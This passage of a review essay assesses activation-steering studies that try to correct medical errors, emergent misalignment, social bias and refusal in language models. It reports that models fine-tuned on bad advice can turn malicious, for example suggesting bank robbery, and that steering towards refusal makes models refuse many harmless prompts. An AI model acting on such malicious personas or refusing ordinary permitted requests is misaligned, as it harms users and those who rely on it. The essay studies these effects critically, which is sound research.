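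| Study | Separate data for selection and testing | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Sakarvadia and colleagues | No, for the layer and strength | Common words, which mostly made the right answer less likely |
| Mack and Turner | Same task with other numbers | Random vectors, which usually just reworded the output |
| Cho and colleagues | Yes | Random features, which ruined the output |
| Miao and colleagues | Yes, and four new benchmarks | None reported |
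| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Yes | Random active features, which corrected a third as many errors |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Yes, and a second collection of X-rays | None reported |

The missing control matters most for the medical reports. An edit that only made a model write more would recover some missing findings and add some false ones, as the edit to RadVLM did, and it would raise the GREEN score. Boosting random features until the reports were equally long would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right features.

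## Trials in which the model knew the answer but steering did not fix it

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found features that predicted errors, but steering those features seldom corrected the errors. Two medical trials from 2026 had the same problem, although there was more reason to think that the model had the information it needed. In one, a probe distinguished dangerous patient messages from harmless ones far better than the model's replies did. In the other, the model usually answered correctly when asked the same question ten times. The model "knew" the answer in a different sense in each trial, which affects what kind of repair could work.

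### Missed hazards in patient messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on clinical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent attention. The test used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, and physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

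Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general chat model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, a model that computes the strengths of 33,732 named concepts and lets users overwrite those strengths, detected 51 (35%). Yet a probe on Qwen's activations at layer 23 separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

The table shows how many missed hazards each intervention corrected and how many detected hazards it lost. The Steerling figures cover only cases that a physician wrote.

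| Intervention | Model | Corrected | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| 20 SAE features clamped | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
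| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that the results suggest fundamental limits to this kind of steering. But the methods failed in very different ways, and some of the failures are weak evidence about steering in general.

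#### Concepts and SAE features

Steerling's concepts should have had little effect, because 99.92% of concept strengths were below 0.01, and the concepts chosen for steering were on average only 0.002 stronger on detected hazards than on missed ones. It is therefore strange that setting 20 concepts to zero made the model miss more than half of the hazards it had detected.

Random sampling may explain why Steerling's replies changed even when random concepts were zeroed. Basu and colleagues generated the original replies at temperature 1, where the model draws each token at random according to its probability, so a tiny edit can lead to a different reply. They mention switching to the most likely token only for the patching and vector tests. After they zeroed random concepts, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its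 first reply hardly predicted its second. Running the model twice with no edit would show how much of the change came from sampling, but they report no such run.

The SAE itself is another reason to treat this result as weak evidence. It had 16,384 features, but Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 tokens from the 400 cases, fewer than four per feature. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, whereas an SAE is supposed to describe an activation with only a few. Because 3,695 features were significantly associated with hazards, clamping 20 of them may have changed very little.

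Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But Rushing and Nanda found that such compensation is partial and varies between prompts, whereas Basu and colleagues saw no verdict change, even when they steered random features or doubled the strength. An edit that was too small, or a bug in the code that applied it, would explain this better. Measuring how far the activations moved, or steering a behaviour known to respond, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

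#### The vector that partly worked

The remaining two methods, a truthfulness vector and what is called activation patching, are almost the same. Both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the residual stream at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At strength 5, the net gain was 11 cases for patching and 10 for the truthfulness vector.

At strength 10, the truthfulness vector raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80. It changed 23 verdicts, 19 of them for the better, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at this strength. But the random direction did harm at strength 5, so the direction probably mattered at strength 10 as well.

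The true correction rate could be higher or lower than the reported 24%. The vector came from the same 144 hazards used to test it, so it may do worse on new cases. But steering worked best at a strength of 10, the highest tested, so stronger steering might have corrected more errors.

More seriously, they counted false alarms only before steering. Qwen originally raised false alarms in 40 of the 256 harmless cases and handled the other 216 correctly. The vector pushes towards replies that recommend urgent help, so it could make such advice more common in harmless cases too. If it caused false alarms in more than 15 of those 216 cases (about 7%), total correct verdicts would fall. Steering might still be worthwhile, because missing an emergency is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but nobody can judge this without counting the false alarms after steering.

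#### How much Qwen knew

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen knew and what it did. They subtract the share of hazards detected, 45%, from the probe's AUROC, 98%, but these numbers measure different things. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were correct in 70%.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the list of phrases, which missed advice in the third person such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 105, so in about half of the 79 "missed" hazards, Qwen had already given suitable advice in other words. Basu and colleagues point out that the list applies equally to steered and unsteered replies. But a reply could still count as a "correction" if steering only changed the wording of advice that was already adequate.

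The probe may also have relied partly on differences in vocabulary and style between the hazard and harmless cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that identified only the source of each case would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at layer 0, where activations reflect little more than the words themselves. Testing the probe on the physician-written cases alone would show how much it relied on those differences.

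Finally, the vector trials used the truthfulness vector, which distinguishes detected hazards from missed ones, rather than the direction that distinguishes hazards from harmless cases. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.50, where 1 would mean the same direction, so the trials do not show whether steering along the hazard direction would have worked better.

### Errors on questions the model usually gets right

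Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* searched more thoroughly. The main trial ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,273 test questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA.

To find errors the model could avoid, Liu generated ten solutions to each of 10,178 training questions. If at least six were right, Liu labeled any wrong solution longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". More than 99% of wrong solutions were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. It does not show that thinking too long caused the error. Overthinking made up 31% of all wrong solutions. Most of the others involved false medical facts or faulty logic.

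The signal was much weaker than in the triage trial. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class. It recognised only 34% of the overthinking errors. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct solutions with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the residual stream. They included average differences between right and wrong solutions, the directions the probes used, vectors computed at the end of the prompt, edits to several layers at once, and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably raised accuracy. The largest gain was 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, and several did significant harm.

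| Intervention | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for each type of error | 32.0% | 17.4% | −0.2 points |
| Same, computed at the end of the prompt | 34.7% | 16.4% | +1.6 |
| Overthinking probe's direction, double strength | 33.7% | 22.4% | −3.8 |
| Direction shared by all errors | 28.2% | 33.7% | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | 31.3% | 20.7% | −3.6 |

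Every intervention in the table, including those that lowered accuracy, corrected about a third of the wrong answers. Steering in any direction may correct this many by disturbing the model's reasoning. The interventions differed mainly in how many right answers they made wrong. About 65% of answers were right at the start, so making 17% of those wrong was enough to cancel the gains.

A single comparison could have missed a small benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ if the true effect were at least 2.5 points. That calculation seems to treat the results as independent, but they come from the same questions and closely related vectors. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a benefit of one or two points.

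The test may also have contained too few overthinking errors. Liu identified overthinking at temperature 0.8 but tested steering at 0.1, where the model answers most of the overthinking questions correctly. Many of the remaining errors probably came from gaps in knowledge, which steering cannot fill. In a smaller test of 300 questions at temperature 0.8, steering still corrected only 29 answers and made 49 correct answers wrong. However, each answer in that test was the majority of three solutions, which would already have removed some overthinking errors.

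#### Checking that the steering worked at all

Unlike Basu and colleagues, Liu used the same code on a behaviour that researchers already know how to steer, the refusal of harmful requests. The unsteered model refused four of 50 borderline requests, and steering towards refusal raised this to at most nine. For seven requests, the model refused more often when steered towards refusal than when steered towards compliance, and no request showed the reverse. The code could therefore change behaviour in a chosen direction, although steering towards compliance had no clear effect.

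This control doesn't show that the settings suited medical reasoning. It used later layers and stronger pushes. Also, a refusal usually depends on the first few words, while an exam answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

### The specificity ratio and entanglement

Liu suggests that steering failed because the overthinking direction also carries information the model needs to solve the question, which Liu calls entanglement. If so, a probe can use the direction to detect an error, but adding the vector also disturbs the information the model needs.

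The specificity ratio is meant to measure it. For each of the three types of error, Liu computed a vector v from the average activation of wrong solutions to that of correct ones. The average of the three vectors is the shared direction. The ratio is the share of v's squared length that remains after removing the part along the shared direction:

specificity = |v − (part of v along the shared direction)|² / |v|²

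If θ is the angle between v and the shared direction, this equals sin²θ. The value for overthinking was 0.119, so the overthinking vector is about 20° from the shared direction. The value for refusal was 0.999, so the refusal vector is almost perpendicular to the shared direction.

Liu proposes the ratio as a possible check before steering, because refusal responded to steering and overthinking did not. But the comparison is uneven, because the overthinking vector is one of the three that define the shared direction and the refusal vector is not. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would also be almost perpendicular to the shared one and would score above 0.999 on average. When Liu included refusal in the average, the difference narrowed, with overthinking at 0.335 and refusal at 0.851. Two behaviours are also too few to establish a threshold.

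A low ratio shows that overthinking errors differ from correct solutions in much the same way as other errors do, which is not enough to establish entanglement. The interventions provide the evidence that this direction matters for reasoning. Adding the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and erasing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6. Erasing each of ten random directions, on 300 questions, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and the largest drop was 2.0 points.

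Liu acknowledges another explanation that fits these results equally well, in which the overthinking direction is itself a necessary part of correct reasoning. A more flexible edit might be able to change one of two overlapping signals and leave the other alone, but it could not do this if there is only one signal.

Some results fit neither account easily. The vectors for individual error types point mostly along the shared direction, yet adding them at the same strength had no net effect, while adding the shared direction did great damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, overthinking had a similarly low ratio of 0.152, but adding the shared direction raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. If entanglement caused the damage in Llama, it is unclear why there was no similar damage in Qwen.

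A simpler explanation is that many of these errors are slips with no constant cause. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe identified overthinking with only 54.4% balanced accuracy, where 50% is guessing. The error apparently develops during the solution, perhaps at a different step each time, so a vector fixed in advance may have nothing consistent to correct. In line with this, the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with whether steering helped (−0.002).

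### What helped instead

#### An edit that depends on the activation

Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to edit the activations at layer 16. It takes in the residual stream h and computes a different change for each activation:

new h = h + g(h)

Training moved the activations of overthinking solutions towards the average for correct solutions and penalised changes to activations from correct solutions. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7% (2.8 points before rounding). The intervention corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong.

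Those figures give a correction rate of about 33% and a disruption rate of about 12%. The adapter was no better than the fixed vectors at correcting wrong answers, but it broke fewer right ones. This supports the idea that a more selective edit can avoid some of the damage. But the gain is fairly uncertain, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs and Liu reports only one trained adapter.

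#### Taking a vote

Sampling ten solutions and choosing the most common answer raised accuracy on the test questions by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. On the training questions, voting corrects every overthinking error by definition, since at least six of the ten solutions are right. The gain on the test questions does not follow from that definition, and it fits the explanation that many of the errors are slips, because voting corrects a slip that happens in only three solutions out of ten.

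Voting over ten solutions takes ten times as much computing, but most of the benefit comes with fewer. Voting over three solutions gave 69.2%, and voting over five gave 71.8%. Using a probe to pick the best solution gave 70.6% with three solutions and 70.7% with ten. The probe may therefore do better than voting when there are few solutions, but the 1.4-point difference at three could be chance.

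At least one of the ten solutions was right on 94.2% of the questions. This is a poor estimate of how much the model knows, because random guessing among five options would give at least one right answer in ten attempts on 89% of questions.

#### Declining to answer

A probe can also be useful without changing the model. Liu trained one to predict whether a finished solution was correct, and withheld the answers it rated lowest. On the test questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. Of the 60% of answers the probe rated highest, 72.3% were correct, 5.5 points more than among all answers.

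The model would answer about 764 of the 1,273 questions and get 212 wrong, instead of answering all of them and getting 423 wrong. The 509 withheld answers would include about 211 wrong ones and 298 right ones. Withholding them is worthwhile only if someone, such as a doctor, can take over those questions.

Steering can also produce abstentions directly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. They called an error uncertain if, in five further attempts, the model never gave the right answer and repeated its original wrong answer at most twice. Steering turned an additional 18% to 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of the errors that the model repeated consistently. It also made the models withhold 1% to 7% of their right answers.

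The same steering made the models more cautious but did not help them recall the correct answer. Among errors where the model had given the right answer in at least one sample, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction.

### Why decoding and correcting are different achievements

A probe can predict the correct answer from some combination of a model's activations even when changing those activations doesn't correct the model's answer. Yan and Yao found the same mismatch in insecure code, where the attention heads that best predicted the answer were not those with the largest effects on it.

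The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that adds it. Suppose activation A is the concept's strength plus background noise, and activation B is the noise alone. Subtracting B from A gives the concept's strength exactly, so the best probe uses the direction (1, −1). But inputs with and without the concept differ on average only in A, so the direction that adds the concept is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower B, which has nothing to do with the concept.

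Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern for truthfulness. They compared directions at strengths that caused equal changes on unrelated text. The direction that best distinguished true answers from false ones moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the average-difference direction did. For sentiment, though, the best probe direction steered about as well as the average-difference direction.

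This cannot explain all the failures, because several trials steered with average differences. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) did so in *Detection Without Correction*, trying to correct false answers to general-knowledge questions in seven models. They tested six steering strengths in each model and corrected no answers. But they changed only one layer at one position, and they report no control showing that the edit could affect the answers. They acknowledge that a poorly chosen intervention could have caused the failure.

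#### Separating a wrong target from an ineffective edit

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) show in *Legible Failures* that a probe's reading can sometimes be used to correct the model's answer. Their prompts assigned a different task to each of six named things, added filler text, and then asked for one of the assignments. When the probe's reading differed from the model's answer, they pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct answer.

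Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average and by 43 points in the best case. The edits changed 3% to 36% of the right answers to wrong ones, mostly because the probe made mistakes. Random directions of the same size corrected 2% to 18% of the errors.

They then repeated the edit with the correct answer as the target. If this also fails, the problem lies in where or how the edit acts. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, this edit fixed only 18% of the errors, so even a perfect probe would have helped little with it. In other models, it fixed up to 100%.

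Steering can also fail because the probe picks the wrong answer, even when the model's error could be fixed by pushing towards the correct one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied the method to Pythia-1.4B at several stages of its training. At an early stage, pushing towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, but pushing towards the probe's answer fixed only 56. The two edits are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference came entirely from errors where the probe chose the wrong answer. By the end of training, pushing towards the probe's answer fixed 174 of 271 errors and raised overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

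Steering can also fail when researchers know which layers are responsible for an error. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) traced wrong plus and minus signs in calculations to late layers in five models. One kind of edit reversed 13 of 14 errors in one test but hardly any in Phi-4, where about 15 layers redundantly write the sign.

Steering can work even when the logit lens usually fails to show the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In one model, steering gave the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens showed it among the ten highest-scoring tokens in only 5.6% of cases. So the poor match between the overthinking direction and the output tokens, which Liu cites as a sign that steering would fail, is evidently not conclusive.

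#### Which failures are limits of the method

In the triage trial, all the cases that counted were hazards and the vector pushed towards detecting hazards, so the target was always right and the probe's accuracy did not cause the failure. The edit was too weak, acted in the wrong place or used a poor direction, all of which are limits of the methods tested. The gains at higher strengths support this. The SAE result cannot count against SAE steering in general until someone repeats the test with a better SAE and shows that the edit changes the activations.

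Liu's trial is stronger evidence against a whole class of repairs because it covered many vectors, layers and strengths. But that evidence is limited to fixed vectors in two models of similar size, and the adapter's gain suggests that using fixed vectors was part of the reason steering failed.

The trials also differed in what they steered the model towards. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed it towards a particular answer, and Basu and colleagues pushed it towards raising an alarm. Liu pushed it towards the activations typical of correct solutions, which don't specify whether the answer to a given question is A or C. The model still has to work that out, because a vector that is the same for every question can't supply the answer to each one.

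## Experiments on misaligned, biased and unsafe answers

A fixed vector is more likely to work when the problem is a model's conduct. A rule against recommending bank robbery applies whatever the user asks, so the same vector could improve many different replies. Measuring the improvement is harder, because there is no answer key. Whether a reply counts as misaligned, biased or unsafe depends on a policy and on the judge that applies it, usually another language model.

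### Measuring a repair with a judge

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. An edit that turned every reply into gibberish would therefore reduce the misalignment rate to zero, so the rate means little without the share of incoherent replies.

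Replies also vary from one sample to the next. Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each of eight questions and compared rates of the behaviour before and after steering. The comparison shows how much the behaviour changed overall, but it doesn't pair each original reply with a steered one, so it gives no correction rate or disruption rate.

The judge also makes mistakes. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which studies how models drift from their usual assistant character, the judge's verdicts matched a person's on 91.6% of 200 replies. That agreement is high enough to detect a large drop in harmful replies, but not to distinguish a rate of 1% from 3%.

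A change that stops a reply from being harmful may not make it a good reply. *REINS* (2026) suppressed SAE features linked to harmful text, which reduced harmful replies but often didn't produce an explicit refusal. Boosting refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful replies. Only using both methods together did well on both measures. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of models that use tools, sets three conditions for a repair. The new decision must be right, decisions that were already right must stay right, and the whole confidence interval must clear a threshold set in advance.

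### Features that change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one narrow topic can make it give malicious answers about unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in two steps. They first ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and, of the 2.1 million features in an SAE, kept the 1,000 whose average strength had increased most. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations, sampled replies and had a judge grade them. For the most promising features, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

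Adding the ten remaining features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others are active on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues explain that the model learned many characters during its original training and that bad advice is typical of some of them, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters and their other habits.

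Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out two weaknesses in this method. It requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Also, the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the first step may discard the features that do.

The earlier results support the second criticism. Six of the ten features that steered misalignment most strongly ranked below 100th by increase in strength, and one ranked 573rd. Vetter and colleagues repeated the comparison in four open models and found no correlation between how much a feature had changed and how well it steered.

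### Ranking features by their contribution to a bad reply

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's alternative uses only the misbehaving model. They choose prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and collect pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. Then they estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad answer.

Let h be the residual stream at one token of the prompt, h̄ its average over many prompts, d the feature's direction and G the gradient of the reply's log probability with respect to h. Then

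attribution = (G·d) × ((h − h̄)·d)

This is the same gradient estimate as in the imaginary decimal example, but it compares the feature with its average level instead of with zero. It predicts how much returning the feature to that average would lower the log probability.

The two replies follow the same prompt, so h is the same for both and only the gradients differ:

difference in attribution = ((G for the bad reply − G for the good reply)·d) × ((h − h̄)·d)

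Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each unit adds 0.20 to the log probability of the bad reply and 0.05 to that of the good one. The difference is (0.20 − 0.05) × 3 = 0.45, so returning the feature to its average would multiply the odds of the bad reply against the good one by about 0.64. A feature that adds the same amount to both log probabilities, perhaps because it concerns the topic, has a difference of zero however active it is.

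Monitor also multiplied activation by gradient when it traced the 9.11 error, but it had no good reply to subtract. Averaging over tokens and pairs removes more noise. But the estimate covers only the prompt's tokens, so it misses features that become active only while the model writes its reply.

#### Two case studies

The first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of replies and kept the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The output tokens closest to these features' directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

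The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. This time there were 148 pairs.

In both cases they subtracted each feature from the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour decreased, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new replies. Many of the features reduced or induced the behaviour, with effects outside the typical range for random features. The top 100 by attribution contained more such features than the top 100 by change in strength, and their average effect was larger.

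This is good evidence that attribution is the better way to make a short list, but weaker evidence that the older method would miss the best features, because Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 candidates, not 100.

The same feature ranked first in both case studies. It is most active on emotional political argument, and adding it produced aggressive and incendiary text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It raised misalignment by 53% in one well-behaved model and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, more than any other feature they tested. (The 53% must be percentage points, since that model had shown no misalignment to begin with.)

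Those two figures measure how much damage the feature can do to a good model. A repair depends on whether subtracting the feature fixes a misaligned model, and a feature that can cause a behaviour isn't always the best one for removing it. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did not consistently reverse it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also report no test of general capability, so it is unknown whether subtracting the feature makes the model less capable.

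#### Strengthening what fine-tuning had weakened

OpenAI's companion post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that weakened most during fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of them concern answering questions or giving advice. The feature that weakened most is especially active on the marker that opens each assistant message. Strengthening it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. Every other feature that reduced misalignment increased incoherence.

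Weakening these features in the original model caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that they protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic and sarcastic features cause it. As with the parentheses in Python, a correction may outweigh the cause of an error without removing it.

A low misalignment score doesn't mean the advice has become accurate. Wang and colleagues' definition of misalignment covers malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a model could pass this test and still give wrong health advice in a calm, helpful tone.

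Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results in open models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, boosting a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned replies from 55 to 4 out of 240 (22.9% to 1.7%). Changing the best feature cut them from 20.7% to 2.5% in Qwen 2.5 and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2. These are the best results from many features and strengths, and the test used only eight questions. Models fine-tuned on bad security advice were harder to repair than those fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

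Their random control also covers only half of the claim. Random features almost never made a good model misaligned, but they could still make a misaligned model better. Many kinds of disturbance might interrupt a malicious character, just as many turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Steering against social bias

Anthropic's earlier *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views. It added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Accuracy changed little for any feature at strengths between −5 and 5. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

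Within the safe range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Boosting one labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, by about 3%. The age bias score fell by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while BBQ accuracy held steady.

Some features had effects that would not be expected from their labels. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration itself increased it by only 3.9 points.

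Anthropic's explanation is that a feature's label describes the texts that activate it, not necessarily its effect on the output. For example, a feature active on discussions of gender bias may make gender more prominent in the model's answers. All 29 features concerned bias or politics, so it is also unclear how much of the change in age bias an unrelated feature of the same strength would have caused.

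Later work has tried removing information about social groups instead of promoting neutrality. In tests on hiring decisions, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) removed the directions for demographic attributes from the activations of four models. In realistic settings where prompts telling the models to avoid bias were unreliable, this reduced bias to below 2.4% in every case and usually below 1%.

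Reducing bias inside a model doesn't always reduce it equally in the output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reduced the gender signal inside models that make recommendations, but the recommendations for men and women did not converge to the same degree. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods on three small models, and none closed more than 20% of the gap between the original bias score and a perfect one. The models already scored well, which left less obvious bias to correct.

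### Amplifying refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded the features that were active while it refused, which numbered fewer than 100. They then tested candidate features on 250 prompts sampled from the Wild Guard benchmark, clamping each feature's activation to 12, and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals most consistently.

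The table shows the results with this feature clamped to 10 or 12, and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The multi-turn attacks lead the model towards a harmful answer over several messages.

| | Original | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
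| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping to 10 raised refusals of harmful prompts by 32.3 points and of harmless prompts by 34.6 points. The model refused more often but was no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. If answering a harmful prompt were as bad as refusing a harmless one, clamping would help only where more than about 52% of prompts were harmful. A harmful answer may be much worse, though. Many of the harmless Wild Guard prompts also imitate attacks, so clamping would probably cause fewer needless refusals of ordinary requests.

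The fall in accuracy is more surprising, because questions about mathematics are unrelated to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The steered model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other options.

To test whether the refusal feature itself caused the loss of accuracy, they clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy sometimes fell further, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing any feature to a high value on every input. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, with its refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts rising from 59.8% to 80.0% and its MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

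Boosting refusal doesn't always reduce a model's general accuracy much. When Cho and colleagues boosted it in Gemma-2-2B at normal strength, MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Increasing the strength by half didn't increase refusals of harmful requests, but it raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.9% to 36.7%. At double the normal strength, the model broke down and refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

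It is also unsettled whether SAE features are the right tool. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compared them with a single refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, using edits of the same size. Boosting SAE features suppressed more harmful replies but ruined the model's reasoning, while adding the single direction left its capabilities intact. SAE features were more precise for removing refusals. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) found that steering with SAE features gave the best balance of safety and usefulness among adjustable methods in four models.

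### Side effects compared with broken answers

The same set of questions usually reveals both the corrections and the disruptions in a factual test. In a safety test, the gains appear on harmful prompts but most of the losses appear elsewhere, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark of only harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues' accuracy figures allow a rough comparison with the factual trials. Under the milder refusal setting, accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 58.6%, so at least 15% of the right answers became wrong, and more if steering also corrected some. Under the stronger setting, with the feature clamped to 12, at least 48% became wrong on MMLU and 57% on GSM8K. In the factual trials, Cho and colleagues' steering made about 2.5% of right answers wrong on MMLU, and steering Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks did so to 15%. The milder refusal setting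 was therefore about as disruptive as the worse of these two factual trials, and the stronger one was far more disruptive.

A model's behavior can also be easier to correct than its knowledge. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Cho and colleagues' main method corrected 801 answers and made 70 correct answers wrong. A version that kept only the features that had helped on validation questions corrected 1,589 and made none wrong. The right answer to all of these questions is that the text doesn't give enough information, so pushing the model toward that answer is appropriate for all of them. On the unambiguous questions, where the right answer varies, the main method corrected 341 answers and made 124 correct answers wrong.

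Steering can have side effects that tests of knowledge and reasoning don't detect. Siu and colleagues discarded any steering setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts, and the remaining settings changed reasoning scores by less than 2 points on average. But removing refusals still made models more sycophantic, and steering against false statements shifted one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Without the filter, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or false statements.

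One way to limit the damage is to act only when the activations leave their normal range. *The Assistant Axis* uses a direction v that runs from other characters towards the usual assistant, and a minimum τ:

new h = h + (τ − h·v)·v if h·v is below τ; otherwise h stays the same

Applying this method to several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful character by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using the same kinds of tests, so the result may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

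Another way is to steer only on prompts that seem to need it. In *REINS*, a gate of this kind kept the safety gains and removed many of the side effects. It worked less well against bias in Siu and colleagues' tests, because questions about bias look so much like ordinary prompts that the gate turned steering on too often.

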